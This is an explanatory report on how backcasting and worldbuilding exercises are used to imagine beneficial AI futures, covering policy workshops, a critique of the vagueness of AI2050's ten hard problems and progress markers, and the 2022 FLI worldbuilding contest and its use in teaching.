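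| The task | Explain how one future came about | Find EU policies that make the most of one future | Find actions worth starting in 2026 under either future |

In *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues describe how the CEPS researchers started from four uncertainties: whether countries will coordinate their governance of AI, whether markets or governments will direct research, whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and whether AI will replace workers or assist them. One group of experts filled in four sketches that combined governance with research. The other filled in four that combined the pace of AI with its effect on work. Both groups wrote "headlines from 2045" to help picture each future. Everyone then voted on which sketches from the two sets were most likely to occur together. They linked market-led research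 to rapid progress and automation, and government-led research to slower progress and AI that assists workers.

The organisers then paired global coordination with the fast, disruptive world and fragmentation with the gentler one. They chose this over the more obvious opposite pairing to avoid a plain utopia and a plain dystopia. On the second day, each group took one of the two worlds and worked backwards from it to policies for a European "ecosystem of excellence" in AI.

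In the fast world, the experts sorted their proposals by difficulty. They thought governments could soon offer tax incentives for retraining and industries could set standards for data quality. Giving workers a voice across all professions would be harder. Sharing out the gains from automation and shortening the working week were long-term, politically difficult goals. The group could not work out what return investors would get if AI made production almost free, or who would pay for the next data centre. Participants often proposed a universal basic income, but they never settled who would fund or run it, or how much people would receive.

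The group with the slower world proposed publicly governed computing centres, support for small specialised AI companies, and AI lessons for workers and the public. It would require some health, safety and education services to use AI, and would carefully assess whether the AI worked. Older workers who could not retrain might retire early, and firms that gained most from AI might pay more tax.

Aires Gomes and colleagues state that the experts were not working with a desired future, and that they found it difficult to strengthen Europe's position without departing from the scenario they had been given. The thriving European ecosystem was the desired part, and the rest of 2045 was a constraint. This method lies between a backcast and an exploratory scenario. An explanation of a good 2045 may implicitly rely on everything going well at once, whereas the CEPS experts had to work with a world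 that lacked global cooperation or had mass displacement of workers.

The 2026 workshop in Washington was about jobs and income. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes the two versions of 2030. In the Slow version, AI improves more and more slowly and stays mainly in office and knowledge work. Underemployment and unstable incomes spread, but headline unemployment does not rise enough to make governments react. In the Fast version, AI and robotics advance so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the owners of assets take most of the gains. The organisers asked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking in either future.

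Participants refined a starter list of recommendations and voted on it. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports the proposals that attracted more support. In the discussions about the United States, these included:

- higher taxes on the wealth that AI creates, through capital gains or corporate taxes
- wider collective bargaining
- more generous unemployment insurance, open to more people
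- training through community colleges and apprenticeships
- public services that do not depend on having a job, which governments would build by expanding Medicare and Social Security, in case the Fast future leaves no time to create new programmes

In the global discussions, participants favoured open-source models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a voice for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on how it affects jobs.

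Participants disagreed about whether governments should set triggers that expand unemployment insurance automatically, because some thought such policies are only adopted after a crisis. Some of the American group opposed government stakes in AI companies, and the global group objected most to pausing AI agents already in use. For training, the result of the no-regrets test depended on which group applied it. The American group generally wanted training in both futures, while the global group thought it was mostly relevant to the Slow one and preferred public investment and social protection for the Fast one.

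Many participants worried that their proposals might be too small for the Fast future. This may be partly because of the test, which selects actions that make sense in both a mild future and a severe one. Such actions are likely to be moderate, since a measure drastic enough for the severe future may look wasteful in the mild one. The test can therefore exclude the actions that matter most if the severe future arrives. The organisers also brought the starter list, so the results partly reflect what they thought worth discussing. They describe the votes as a snapshot, and planned to publish refined scenarios and recommendations later in 2026.

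### What participants have to do

The hardest part of the task is accepting the vision for a few hours while still criticising the story. The Rising Choir group tended to ask whether its 2045 was believable, a question that participants in a backcast have agreed to put aside. The CEPS organisers had participants judge the story's logic without voting on whether its world was likely. Each group read the other's sketches and put blue dots on features that followed logically from the starting assumptions and red dots on those that did not. In one case, the experts had assumed that states would be weak in a world of coordinated governance and market-led research. After reviewers challenged this, the experts added a version in which coordination gives governments the power to enforce rules on AI.

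Participants also have to name actors and dates, which they are less likely to do in a shorter session. It takes more thought to write that a labour ministry extends unemployment insurance to freelancers in 2029 than to write that "society adapts", but other people can then ask whether the ministry has the power and the money. In the UK government's backcasting worksheet, groups put events on a timeline and pick out the critical ones, which must occur if the preferred future is to happen. They then have 30 minutes to mark each critical event with a coloured dot that shows whether it is wholly, partly or not at all in their control.

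A believable history also includes setbacks. Without them, it gives no guidance for when things go wrong. RAND's organisers asked for surprises that hindered progress as well as ones that helped. In Rising Choir, for example, robots cannot receive software updates over the air because of past security problems. To explain this detail, participants would have to say what went wrong, who noticed and how people recovered.

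Finally, someone has to turn the pathway into a decision that a particular person or body can make now. The RAND workshop spent 45 minutes on this at the end of the day and produced themes. The CEPS and Partnership on AI workshops produced more specific proposals, probably in part because their organisers brought policy questions or draft recommendations. A group can produce something more specific than a theme in a short session if it works for one decision-maker and chooses a small outcome.

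### An illustration: saving sight, from 2050 back to 2027

The following backcast is an illustration. The county, its figures and its future are invented.

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness. AI software can find the damage in photographs. Suppose a county has no regular eye screening in 2027, and 200 of its residents lose their sight to diabetes every year. In the imagined 2050, with AI's help, fewer than 40 do. The county health board is running the exercise to decide what to put in its 2027 budget.

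The board begins with the result and asks what must have been true just before it. To save someone's sight, the county has to photograph the person's eyes, the software has to spot the damage, and a clinic has to treat it in time. If the number of people at risk stays the same and timely treatment always works, then:

people who lose their sight = 200 × (1 − share photographed × share spotted × share treated in time)

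With shares of 95, 95 and 90 per cent, about 38 people a year lose their sight, and the county reaches its goal. If the clinics can treat only 70 per cent of patients in time, about 74 do, and even perfect software would lower that only to 67. To reach the goal, the clinics must treat more than 80 per cent of patients in time, even if the county photographs everybody and the software never misses a case. So the board works back from whatever made it possible to treat that many patients in time.

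| Year | What happened | Who acted | In the board's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 38 people lose their sight to diabetes, down from 200 | The board counts them in its register | Partly |
| 2043 | Clinics treat 90 per cent of patients in time for the first time | Eye specialists and nurses | Partly |
| 2039 | Two new clinics open, with specialists who began training in 2028 | The board | Wholly |
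| 2036 | Screening restarts after new tests on every type of camera | The software company and the national regulator | No |
| 2034 | Pharmacies buy new cameras, the software misses damage in their pictures, and the board halts screening | A hospital doctor notices the late cases | Partly |
| 2031 | Pharmacies begin to take yearly photographs for the software to read | Pharmacies, which the board pays | Partly |
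| 2028 | The medical school admits six extra trainees in eye care | The medical school | Partly |
| 2027 | The budget pays for the training places and a register of sight loss | The board | Wholly |

The board's 2027 decision is to start training specialists and set up a register, and it does not involve buying any AI. Specialists come first because they take longer to train than software takes to install. The board needs the register to know in 2050 whether it has succeeded, and to track progress before then. If the number of people losing their sight has not begun to fall by the mid-2040s, the board can check which of the three shares is too low.

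A critic might object that robots will be treating eyes well before 2039, leaving the six trainees with little to do. The board would need a forecast to settle this, and could ask for one before it pays for the training places. Another team might reach the same vision with a drug that prevents the damage, and then the county would need far fewer clinics. The board could still start the register in 2027, since it would need one on any of these pathways.

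## What has the AI2050 question produced, and are its goals too vague?

The county health board will know in 2050 whether it has succeeded because its goal is a number of people, whereas AI2050's founders chose a goal without a number. They have since added detail in a working list of ten hard problems, and James Manyika later wrote an essay with 31 markers of progress. Anyone who suspects the goals are too vague can test the list and the markers phrase by phrase.

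### From a conference panel to a research fund

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put a version of the question to a panel at an AI conference. In *Getting AI Right*, a 2022 essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Manyika recalls being on the panel but not Russell's exact words or even the answer Manyika gave. In Manyika's version, AI by 2050 has turned out to be hugely beneficial "and generally acknowledged as such". The programme's wording leaves out those last five words. They would have made the outcome easier to check, because pollsters can find out whether people acknowledge a benefit, but there is no agreed way to add up benefits across a whole society.

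Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 in early 2022. Its co-chairs are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Manyika, who became a senior vice president there the same year. Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million over five years to work that is "typically hard to fund". Manyika had complained in *Dædalus* that too much of AI's talent and money went to commercial uses, but the programme could correct this only slightly. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) puts private investment in AI at about $96 billion in 2023, roughly 3,800 times AI2050's $25 million a year.

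The first five fellows included Russell, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the philosopher John Tasioulas. Schmidt Sciences announced a third cohort of 25 fellows in 2024, which brought the total to 71 researchers from 15 disciplines, according to Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*. Another 28 followed in 2025, sharing more than $18 million. The latest cohort, from October 2026, has six senior and 22 early-career fellows, who will receive up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). If nobody has held two fellowships, there have been 127 fellows in total.

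Their subjects vary widely. The philosopher David Danks will spend $1 million studying how AI changes its users' values, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Francis Bach of the French research institute Inria plans an external auditing system to determine when the evidence supports an AI system's action and when the system should defer. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan wants to turn patterns detected by AI into theories people can test. Earlier fellows made self-driving cars safer, built a dataset of human values across cultures, and created Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions for AI systems. Schmidt Sciences counted more than 100 papers and posters by fellows in leading publications in the year before the 2025 announcement.

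It is harder to say how much of this the question produced. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) says that every fellow will "contend with" the question in their research. But the announcements mostly describe what a fellow will study, and seldom explain how that study would lead to a good 2050. Many fellows already led research groups in the same field, and some would have done similar work with other funding.

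### Ten problems, already "solved"

To turn the question into something it could fund, the programme needed an answer to "What happened?" Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, gives one in ten entries. Nine begin with the word "Solved", as if the author were looking back from 2050, and the fourth begins with "Made". They fall into four groups:

| Group | What people have done by 2050 | Examples from the list |
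|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 1. Overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI | Causal reasoning, new scientific theories |
| | 2. Dealt with failures of safety, security and reliability that harm people or erode trust | Bias, misinformation, privacy |
| | 3. Kept increasingly powerful AI under control and aligned with human goals | Systems that rewrite themselves |
| Impact | 4. Used AI on one or more of humanity's greatest challenges | Health, climate, mathematics |
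| | 5. Handled AI's effects on the economy | The future of work, competition |
| | 6. Given people and countries outside AI development access to it and a say in it | Research resources, fair access to benefits |
| Responsibility | 7. Learned to release and use AI responsibly in different settings and cultures | Open-source methods, testing |
| | 8. Managed competition and cooperation between countries and companies | Autonomous weapons, verifiable treaties |
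| Co-evolution | 9. Adapted governments, education and other institutions | Leaders who understand AI |
| | 10. Worked out what it means to be human alongside AI | Purpose in a world without economic striving |

The list takes its tense from backcasting but lacks most of what makes a pathway. It has no dates or order of events, and it seldom identifies who solved the problems. For example, it doesn't show whether the treaties in problem 8 came before or after the breakthroughs in problem 1, though a great deal might depend on that.

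The problems also overlap. Systems of several AI agents appear under problems 1 and 3, and AGI under problems 1, 3 and 8. This matters less for a research fund than it would for a government ministry, because a fellow can work on two problems at once without anyone having to decide which department pays.

Manyika defines "solve" broadly for his list. It can mean to "solve or make dramatic advances on" a problem, or it can mean something different, to make enough progress "to stay significantly ahead" of the difficulties as AI and its uses change. Suppose that in 2050 criminals still use AI to break into computers, but defenders usually stop them. The problem could count as solved under Manyika's definition, though not in the ordinary sense of the word, and it could stop counting as solved a year later if the criminals improve.

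A moving standard makes sense for security, because each improvement in defence gives attackers a reason to try something else. It works less well for problem 10, where it is hard to imagine what staying "significantly ahead" would look like. That problem, which Manyika borrows from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is how people should use their freedom once they no longer have to worry about making a living.

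It is also unclear whether a good 2050 requires solving all ten problems. Problem 1 includes AGI among the possibilities to realise. Yet in RAND's Rising Choir scenario, people have kept AGI from emerging, and the organisers still thought that world broadly desirable. If the scenario is coherent, a good 2050 could leave part of problem 1 unsolved.

### From problems to research agendas

Gavin Leech, Simson Garfinkel and three other researchers bring each problem closer to a plan of work. They restate it as a prediction that begins "By 2050, we will have solved", review important research from 2017 to 2022, and suggest what researchers should do next. They also ask whether "hard" is a euphemism for "wicked", a term from planning for problems that people cannot agree how to state and can never declare finished. They conclude that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions"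 of the problems.

Leech and colleagues' account of the AI of the time shows how the goals might be made more precise. Problem 1 concerns the limitations that hold back further breakthroughs, which is a very broad description. Leech and colleagues give specific examples. Most systems then didn't keep information between sessions, couldn't plan over long periods, and couldn't learn continually while retaining what mattered from before. Researchers can design a test for each of these limitations. On unequal benefits, Leech and colleagues cite commercial software that recognises objects in wealthy households more accurately than objects in poor ones, a gap that researchers can measure and try to reduce.

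Solving a more specific version of a problem may leave much of the original unsolved. Software that recognises a poor family's cooking pot as reliably as a rich family's closes one gap, but the poor family may not be able to afford the phone it runs on.

More specific statements also go out of date sooner. Leech and colleagues reviewed the literature only up to January 2023, and warned that many of their claims about AI's limitations could be "invalid within one or two years". The broad wording of problem 1 has needed no correction, largely because it makes so few claims that could be wrong.

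### Five problems and 31 markers

Manyika returned to the question in 2024 with "Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment", an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's collection on democracy and AI. The essay cuts the ten problems to five and gives each a description, actions to take and markers of progress. The wording of the markers below follows a summary by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger.

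Four of the five problems match the four groups of the earlier list, which Manyika had sketched in the *Dædalus* essay: capable and trustworthy AI, benefits for everyone, responsible use, and society's adaptation. The fifth is alignment, which had been problem 3 and now has its own heading. Manyika treats it as a problem that grows more important as AI becomes more powerful.

The markers are the main addition because they describe signs that people could look for before 2050 to tell whether events are moving in the right direction. There are seven for the first problem and six for each of the others, and they range from international safety standards to a "celebrated genre" of AI-enabled art with its own museum-like institutions. None has a date. The closest to a threshold is that training and using AI should become "orders of magnitude" less resource-intensive, which means at least a hundredfold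 if the plural is literal.

### Which markers could two people agree on?

Planners have standards for judging a vision. In *Quality criteria for visions and visioning in sustainability science* (2014), Arnim Wiek and David Iwaniec proposed ten. A good vision, in their terms, is:

- **visionary**: it describes a desirable future that departs from the present
- **sustainable**: it complies with principles of sustainability
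- **systemic**: it shows how its parts are connected
- **coherent**: its goals are compatible with one another
- **plausible**: evidence, models or working examples support it
- **tangible**: its goals are clear and detailed
- **relevant**: it covers people, their roles and their responsibilities
- **nuanced**: it sets priorities among its goals
- **motivational**: it inspires people to act
- **shared**: the people concerned largely agree on it

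The charge of vagueness mostly concerns three of these criteria. Manyika's list has few tangible goals, since most entries could describe many different worlds. It is weak on relevance in Wiek and Iwaniec's sense, because an entry such as "solved the economic challenges" assigns no role to anyone. It is also short on nuance, because Manyika does not rank the ten problems or explain which should give way when two conflict, as they sometimes will. For example, one of the 2024 markers calls for both openness in AI research and limits on bad actors who exploit that openness. Publishing a powerful model's inner workings may serve one aim at the expense of the other.

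But a list of goals that does worse on these criteria can be better in other ways. Vague goals are easier to share, as the openness workshop's participants found, and a very detailed future may inspire only the people who like the details.

A simple test for tangibility is to imagine two informed people, one hopeful about AI and one suspicious of it, who look at the same evidence in 2035. If both would give the same answer about whether the world has reached a marker, the marker is doing its job. Several of Manyika's come out as follows:

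| Marker, in short | What the two people could look at | Would they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries everywhere have adopted harmonised AI standards | Laws and standards, country by country | Yes, once someone decides how many countries are enough |
| Protocols exist in advance for the emergence of superintelligent AI | Published agreements | Yes about whether they exist, less so about whether they would work |
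| AI uses orders of magnitude fewer resources | Energy or money for each task | Yes, once someone fixes the task and the starting year |
| AI assists workers more than it displaces them | Jobs, wages and output | Only if they first agree how to compare them |
| A "vibrant ecosystem" of people, companies and countries takes part in AI | Numbers of researchers and companies | No, because they can agree on the numbers and differ over "vibrant" |
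| Schools, hospitals and public services make "appropriate use" of AI | Examples of its use | No, because they disagree about what is appropriate |

The marker on resources looks the most scientific, but it still needs work. Leech and colleagues observe that a query to a trained model uses few resources, while the computation used to train leading systems grew ten billionfold in a decade. If each task takes a hundredth of the energy and people run a thousand times as many tasks, total energy use rises tenfold. Two observers could then calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the world had reached the marker, because the hopeful one looked at energy per task and the suspicious one looked at total use.

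Other markers are easy to agree on because so little is needed to meet them. One is that ideas about what it means to be human alongside highly capable AI "have emerged and are being robustly debated". The 2022 issue of *Dædalus* that Manyika edited contains several essays in that debate, so the world had arguably met this marker two years before he set it.

### Rewriting one of them

Manyika hopes for "material progress" on inequalities, within and between countries, that could keep people from taking part in AI. The two observers would have trouble with "material". A tighter version needs a measure, a threshold, a date and somebody responsible. The following is an invented example:

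> By the end of 2035, every company whose AI assistant has more than 100 million users makes sure the assistant answers correctly in each of the 50 most widely spoken languages at least 95 per cent as often as in English. UNESCO tests the assistants every year with new questions about health, farming and the law, and publishes the results.

The companies have to get the share of correct answers to at least 95 per cent of the English share, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has to check that they do. Suppose an assistant answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly in English and 72 per cent in Hausa, a West African language. The ratio is 72 ÷ 90, or 80 per cent, so the company fails. If the Hausa figure rises to 86 per cent, the ratio becomes nearly 96 per cent and the company passes.

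It also passes if it lets the English figure fall to 75 per cent, since 72 ÷ 75 is 96 per cent. That leaves English speakers worse off without helping Hausa speakers. The marker therefore needs a second threshold, such as at least 85 per cent correct in every language. UNESCO also has to keep each year's questions secret until the test, or companies will train their assistants on them.

The rewritten marker is much narrower than Manyika's. It leaves out people who have no phone or electricity, and it doesn't cover who gets to develop AI, as opposed to using it. Covering those would take several more markers, each with its own measure and loopholes. The marker also depends on what companies do by 2035, and a philanthropy has no power to make them do it. If AI2050 wanted a marker it could meet itself, it might promise to pay for the test by 2028 and track the companies' scores without promising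 a result.

### Checking two markers against events

One of Manyika's markers is that AI can develop novel scientific concepts, theories and experiments, and generate "genuinely new insights and discoveries". Manyika (2026) has since concluded, in *Introductory Notes*, which opens an early 2026 *Dædalus* issue on AI and science, that in mathematics AI can find complex constructions but "currently lacks the capacity for deep new insights".

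That judgement follows a study by the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues. They found that systems such as AlphaEvolve are very good at constructing mathematical objects on a large scale, but struggle with problems that nobody can restate as a smooth function to improve step by step. The judgement applies to the systems of the time, and may become outdated as quickly as the limitations that Leech and colleagues listed. Manyika has a stronger example from biology. The AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which scientists had been trying to do for fifty years. Its developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and more than 3.3 million scientists have used them.

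The hopeful and suspicious observers should be able to agree that AlphaFold solved an old problem. They could still disagree about the marker, because it combines several achievements. A prediction is not a theory or an experiment, and a biologist may trust a predicted structure without learning why the protein folds that way. Manyika's 2026 essay has better categories: improved predictions, the ability to search vast numbers of possibilities, truly novel discoveries, and new scientific understanding. It places most examples so far in the first two. An observer could count the advances in each category each year.

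The other marker is that AI has "a bigger effect" by assisting workers than by displacing them. Manyika argues against people who expect mass unemployment in an interview with Newton, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. Some of them had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would disappear within two years. "Well, two years is up. Let's take a look," Manyika says, and offers to bet against anyone who makes the same prediction now.

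Manyika can show that those forecasters were wrong only because they gave a number and a date. The marker has neither, so nobody could bet Manyika on it without first agreeing what it means. The marker also requires that AI has helped workers more than it has displaced them, which doesn't follow from the fact that half of all jobs haven't vanished. To judge that, someone has to compare, say, the pay of a million people whose work became more productive with the losses of 50,000 who were laid off, and decide whether a lost job counts for more than its salary.

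### Why the list might need to be broad

Defenders of the list can reply that it was meant to "drive discovery and crowd talent into the field", as Manyika hoped at the launch, and not to measure progress. The programme wanted philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists, and a goal precise enough for one of these groups may mean nothing to the others. A target such as halving the error rate of language models would have been clearer, but it probably wouldn't have attracted any philosophers. Under the list's ten headings, Tasioulas could work on ethics and Daniela Rus on brain-inspired algorithms.

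This defence is fair, with some limits. Schmidt Sciences chooses fellows through closed nominations and accepts no applications, so the list cannot attract researchers as a public call for proposals does. It can influence the people who nominate and select fellows, but it leaves them a lot of choice, since it is hard to think of a serious AI research project that fits none of the ten problems. The selection of the 28 fellows therefore matters more than the list.

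The funded projects also cover a narrower range than the list of problems. All seven senior fellows of 2025 proposed either to build AI systems, such as an AI chemist and a system that reasons about history, or to explain how AI systems work. None of their projects was mainly about treaties, labour policy or institutional reform, although half of the ten problems involve these. Some of this is unavoidable, since a research fund can't sign a treaty, but it means that much of the imagined 2050 depends on people the programme doesn't fund.

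Precise targets have also caused problems in AI. Machine-learning researchers have long competed on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with scores. Leech and colleagues credit one of them, the image-recognition test ImageNet, with a turning point for the neural networks behind modern AI. They also say that competition for scores leads groups to publish their best results and neglect efficiency and robustness, and that a team can take the lead simply by spending more on computing. New benchmarks often last only months before some system beats them.

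The same can happen to targets for science as a whole. Manyika's 2026 essay cites a study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues of more than 40 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as others and receive five times as many citations. As a group, though, they study a narrower range of questions, because AI works best where data are plentiful. If AI2050 had aimed to double scientists' output, it could have declared success even as the range of questions they studied shrank.

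Manyika also does not claim that the list is "comprehensive, final, or fixed in time", and the 2024 essay ends with an invitation to readers to draw up better lists. This answers the complaint that the list is incomplete, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the list is vague, because people can correct a provisional goal only if they can tell when it has gone wrong. In 2022 Schmidt Futures promised to update the list often, but the current version dates from June 2023. AI has changed a great deal since then, yet the wording is so general that none of it has had to be revised.

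A programme like this could keep its broad headings and require a precise target from each project. Bach's auditing system, for example, might have to catch nine out of ten unjustified actions by 2029, in tests that Bach's team has not seen, while stopping no more than one justified action in fifty. If the system fails, or if AI agents have changed so much by 2028 that the test is pointless, the programme can change that project's target without reconsidering what a good 2050 is.

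## How is the exercise used in teaching?

Teachers put questions similar to AI2050's to people who may know almost nothing about AI, rather than to expert researchers. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran a worldbuilding contest open to anyone. The Foresight Institute followed in 2025 with a free online course.

The exercise appeals partly because beginners can start at once. Someone who cannot explain how a language model works can still describe the hospital they would like to see in 2035 and ask who would pay for it. The forum user elte, who announced Foresight's course on the Effective Altruism Forum, called worldbuilding an "accessible gateway" for newcomers, especially those outside technical fields. elte also conceded that the course would probably offer few new ideas to readers who already worried about AI.

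Organisers also hope that inventing details will make people think about causes and institutions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the institute's co-founders, gives the example of a character who gets into a self-driving car. The writer has to decide who owns the car, whether it spies on its passengers, and what happens if they have been drinking. Yelizarova thinks hopeful futures are harder to imagine than bad ones, because a detailed good future has to include answers to today's problems.

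The contest was also a response to fear. Aguirre compared people who think only about disasters to a parent who imagines every accident a child could have and never considers the child's opportunities. But only the first of the four goals in the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement, more positive thinking about the future, concerned what entrants or the public might gain. The others were ideas for the institute's policy work, new collaborators, and better messaging. A teacher who borrows the format has different priorities and may need different rules.

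### Forty-eight events and two short stories

The contest drew 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*. They had three and a half months to enter and competed for up to $100,000. Judges chose 20 finalists. To encourage teamwork, the organisers gave a team of five twice the prize of a lone winner.

Every team had to describe the year 2045 and accept the same premises:

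- AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
- Life in 2045 is no dystopia, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Each team then wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one data point for every year. Judges marked down teams that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten. Teams also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045. They answered more than a dozen set questions and made a picture, video or piece of music.

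Dates make entrants put events in order, and figures let readers check whether those events are large enough to explain the changes. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) is a complete example, and its figures reveal two gaps that would otherwise be easy to miss. The share of the world's people living in full democracies rises from 9.2 per cent in 2027 to 35.7 per cent in 2032, an increase of more than two billion people. Russia joins a league of 40 democracies during those years, but it has only about 140 million people, so readers have to guess where most of the others live. The timeline also goes from net greenhouse gas emissions of 47 billion tons in 2030 to net removals of 10 billion tons in 2034, and no event in between explains the change.

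The set questions make awkward subjects harder to avoid. Entrants had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent, and to name the human rights that Americans enjoy less fully in 2045 than in 2022. The question about rights is particularly good for a class, because a student cannot answer it without admitting that somebody has lost something. Entrants also had to explain how AGI had stayed safe. In the timeline in *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), an alliance of 90 countries simply agrees in 2034 to impose a set of principles. To answer the set question, dw2 had to expand on this, and described a global AGI safety project built around those principles.

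### What the premises take away

Entrants had to accept as premises that AGI had arrived and that no catastrophe had followed. The organisers said they wanted entrants to concentrate on how the world had avoided wars and upsets in the balance of power. Entrants therefore had to write about safety, but they couldn't conclude that the world had failed to achieve it, that the first country to build AGI had come to dominate the others, or that five years of AGI had made the old centres of power irrelevant.

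Several people who commented on the announcement thought these premises contradicted one another. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so did not believe that any story could be both plausible and consistent with the rules. Another replied that entrants could define AGI modestly and write about a technology that had doubled the rate of economic growth but was still years away from anything more dramatic.

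One of the organisers answered that they had wanted a future that was interesting "but not too interesting", and had changed one thing at a time. The organiser also cited the site Metaculus, where forecasters then gave about a 20 per cent chance that the transition from AGI would take more than 60 months. A backcast can legitimately start from an unlikely premise. But students may forget that they only assumed the balance of power would survive AGI, and leave the class thinking they had learned it. A teacher could have the class write one timeline under the original rules and then revise it with a premise removed, for example by giving one country a two-year lead.

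### A near-war and a treaty

*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Holly Oatley and Diana Gurvich, took a second prize. Wagner is an aerospace engineer, and Oatley, who teaches history, wrote the stories. Wagner explains the plot in the Future of Life Institute's *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?*

The history begins with many small experiments in government. Some governments use prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of a policy and the prices serve as estimates. Some adopt liquid democracy, which lets voters lend their votes to people they trust. Elsewhere, people with shared interests start cities with their own rules. In a summary of the entry, Wagner says the reforms spread because countries copy them to grow faster than their rivals and because each reform makes the next one easier to pass.

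AI develops just as quickly, with no international control. China and the United States let AI systems that neither side fully understands interpret sensor data and dispatch forces. During a standoff, each side's systems treat the other's movements as aggression. Forces move faster and faster until each government thinks the other is invading, but they stop just short of war.

The scare leads every country to sign the Delhi Accords. Governments agree to coordinate research on AI safety and to suppress powerful AI outside the agreement until the research is done. They also set rules to keep economies from becoming spectacularly unequal. After that, people develop AI more slowly and with more control over the results.

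Most of the explanation depends on the step from the near-war to the treaty. That step has some precedent. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, though both continued to build weapons. The Delhi Accords require much more of their signatories. A class could discuss what the leading countries received in return for giving up their lead, and who checked that they had. Because the contest rules exclude a major war, the crisis has to frighten every government without killing many people.

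Wagner later admitted, in a comment on the launch announcement, to having made the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions seem effortless, when it was a long shot that would need many people to work hard.

Mako Yass, who won first prize, also used a scare. In the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, the host gives an example of how this might happen. Researchers examine a new AI system before its release and find that it predicts human extinction within 50 years. Governments then form a global alliance to build AI safely. In dw2's timeline, some disaster leads to new cooperation or wiser public attitudes in six of the first seven years. A team of seven Cambridge researchers, who shared a second prize, relied on money instead. Their world reaches safe AGI thanks to a vast increase in funding for alignment research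 from the late 2020s, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Students who compare these entries can see that government action is the hardest thing to explain, and that a frightening event is the easiest explanation for it.

### The Foresight course

*Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* describes a course that the Foresight Institute made with the Future of Life Institute. The course takes about an hour and a half, and its guest lecturers include Robert Lempert, who ran the RAND workshop. Students fill in the *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet*, which was produced by Foresight's Existential Hope programme.

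The exercise is set in an imagined 2035 in which AI is a powerful tool under human direction. But automation has disrupted office and knowledge work, governments have been slow to respond, and many people are missing out on the benefits. Students therefore have to deal with inequality, which an entrant in the 2022 contest could have presented as solved without showing how. They don't have to explain how people keep AI under control, because the scenario assumes they do.

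The worksheet has 30 questions in five assignments. The right-hand column shows the answers of a fictional student who wants to help tenants.

| Assignment | What students write | An invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hope | Something that gives them hope, why it matters, and a one-line vision | To give tenants who face eviction legal help they can afford |
| 2. Technology | The problem it solves, how life differs, what AI adds, who develops it, and side effects | The city's legal-aid office runs an AI legal assistant. Landlords buy similar software, and the courts receive far more filings |
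| 3. Values | Three to five values, and a form of governance that upholds at least two of them | Fairness, privacy and honesty. An ombudsman checks a sample of the advice and publishes the errors |
| 4. Backcast | Events in 2030 and 2033, a sign of success in 2035, an obstacle, other possible paths, an action for today, and a self-critique | 2030: the office pays for a trial. 2033: the courts accept the assistant's filings. 2035: half as many tenants with a valid defence lose their homes |
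| 5. Summary | Two technologies, an institution, a changed sector, a crisis and its solution, and another self-critique | In 2031 the assistant relies on a repealed law and 300 tenants lose their cases. Lawyers now check every update |

The fourth assignment has "backcasting" in its title, but students write down what happened in 2030, then 2033, then 2035. They know where the story has to end, but telling it forwards makes it easy to leave out a step. Starting from 2035 instead, the invented student would first have to explain why judges accepted the filings. The judges would have wanted to know how often the assistant made mistakes, so somebody must have published its error rate by 2032, and the ombudsman must have started work before that. In the forward version, the ombudsman appears under values but not in the history.

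The worksheet also has no space for events before 2030, except for one action that somebody could take today. For a student in 2026, that leaves out the four years they can influence most. A teacher can fix both problems by adding a row for 2028 and having the class fill in the sheet from the bottom up.

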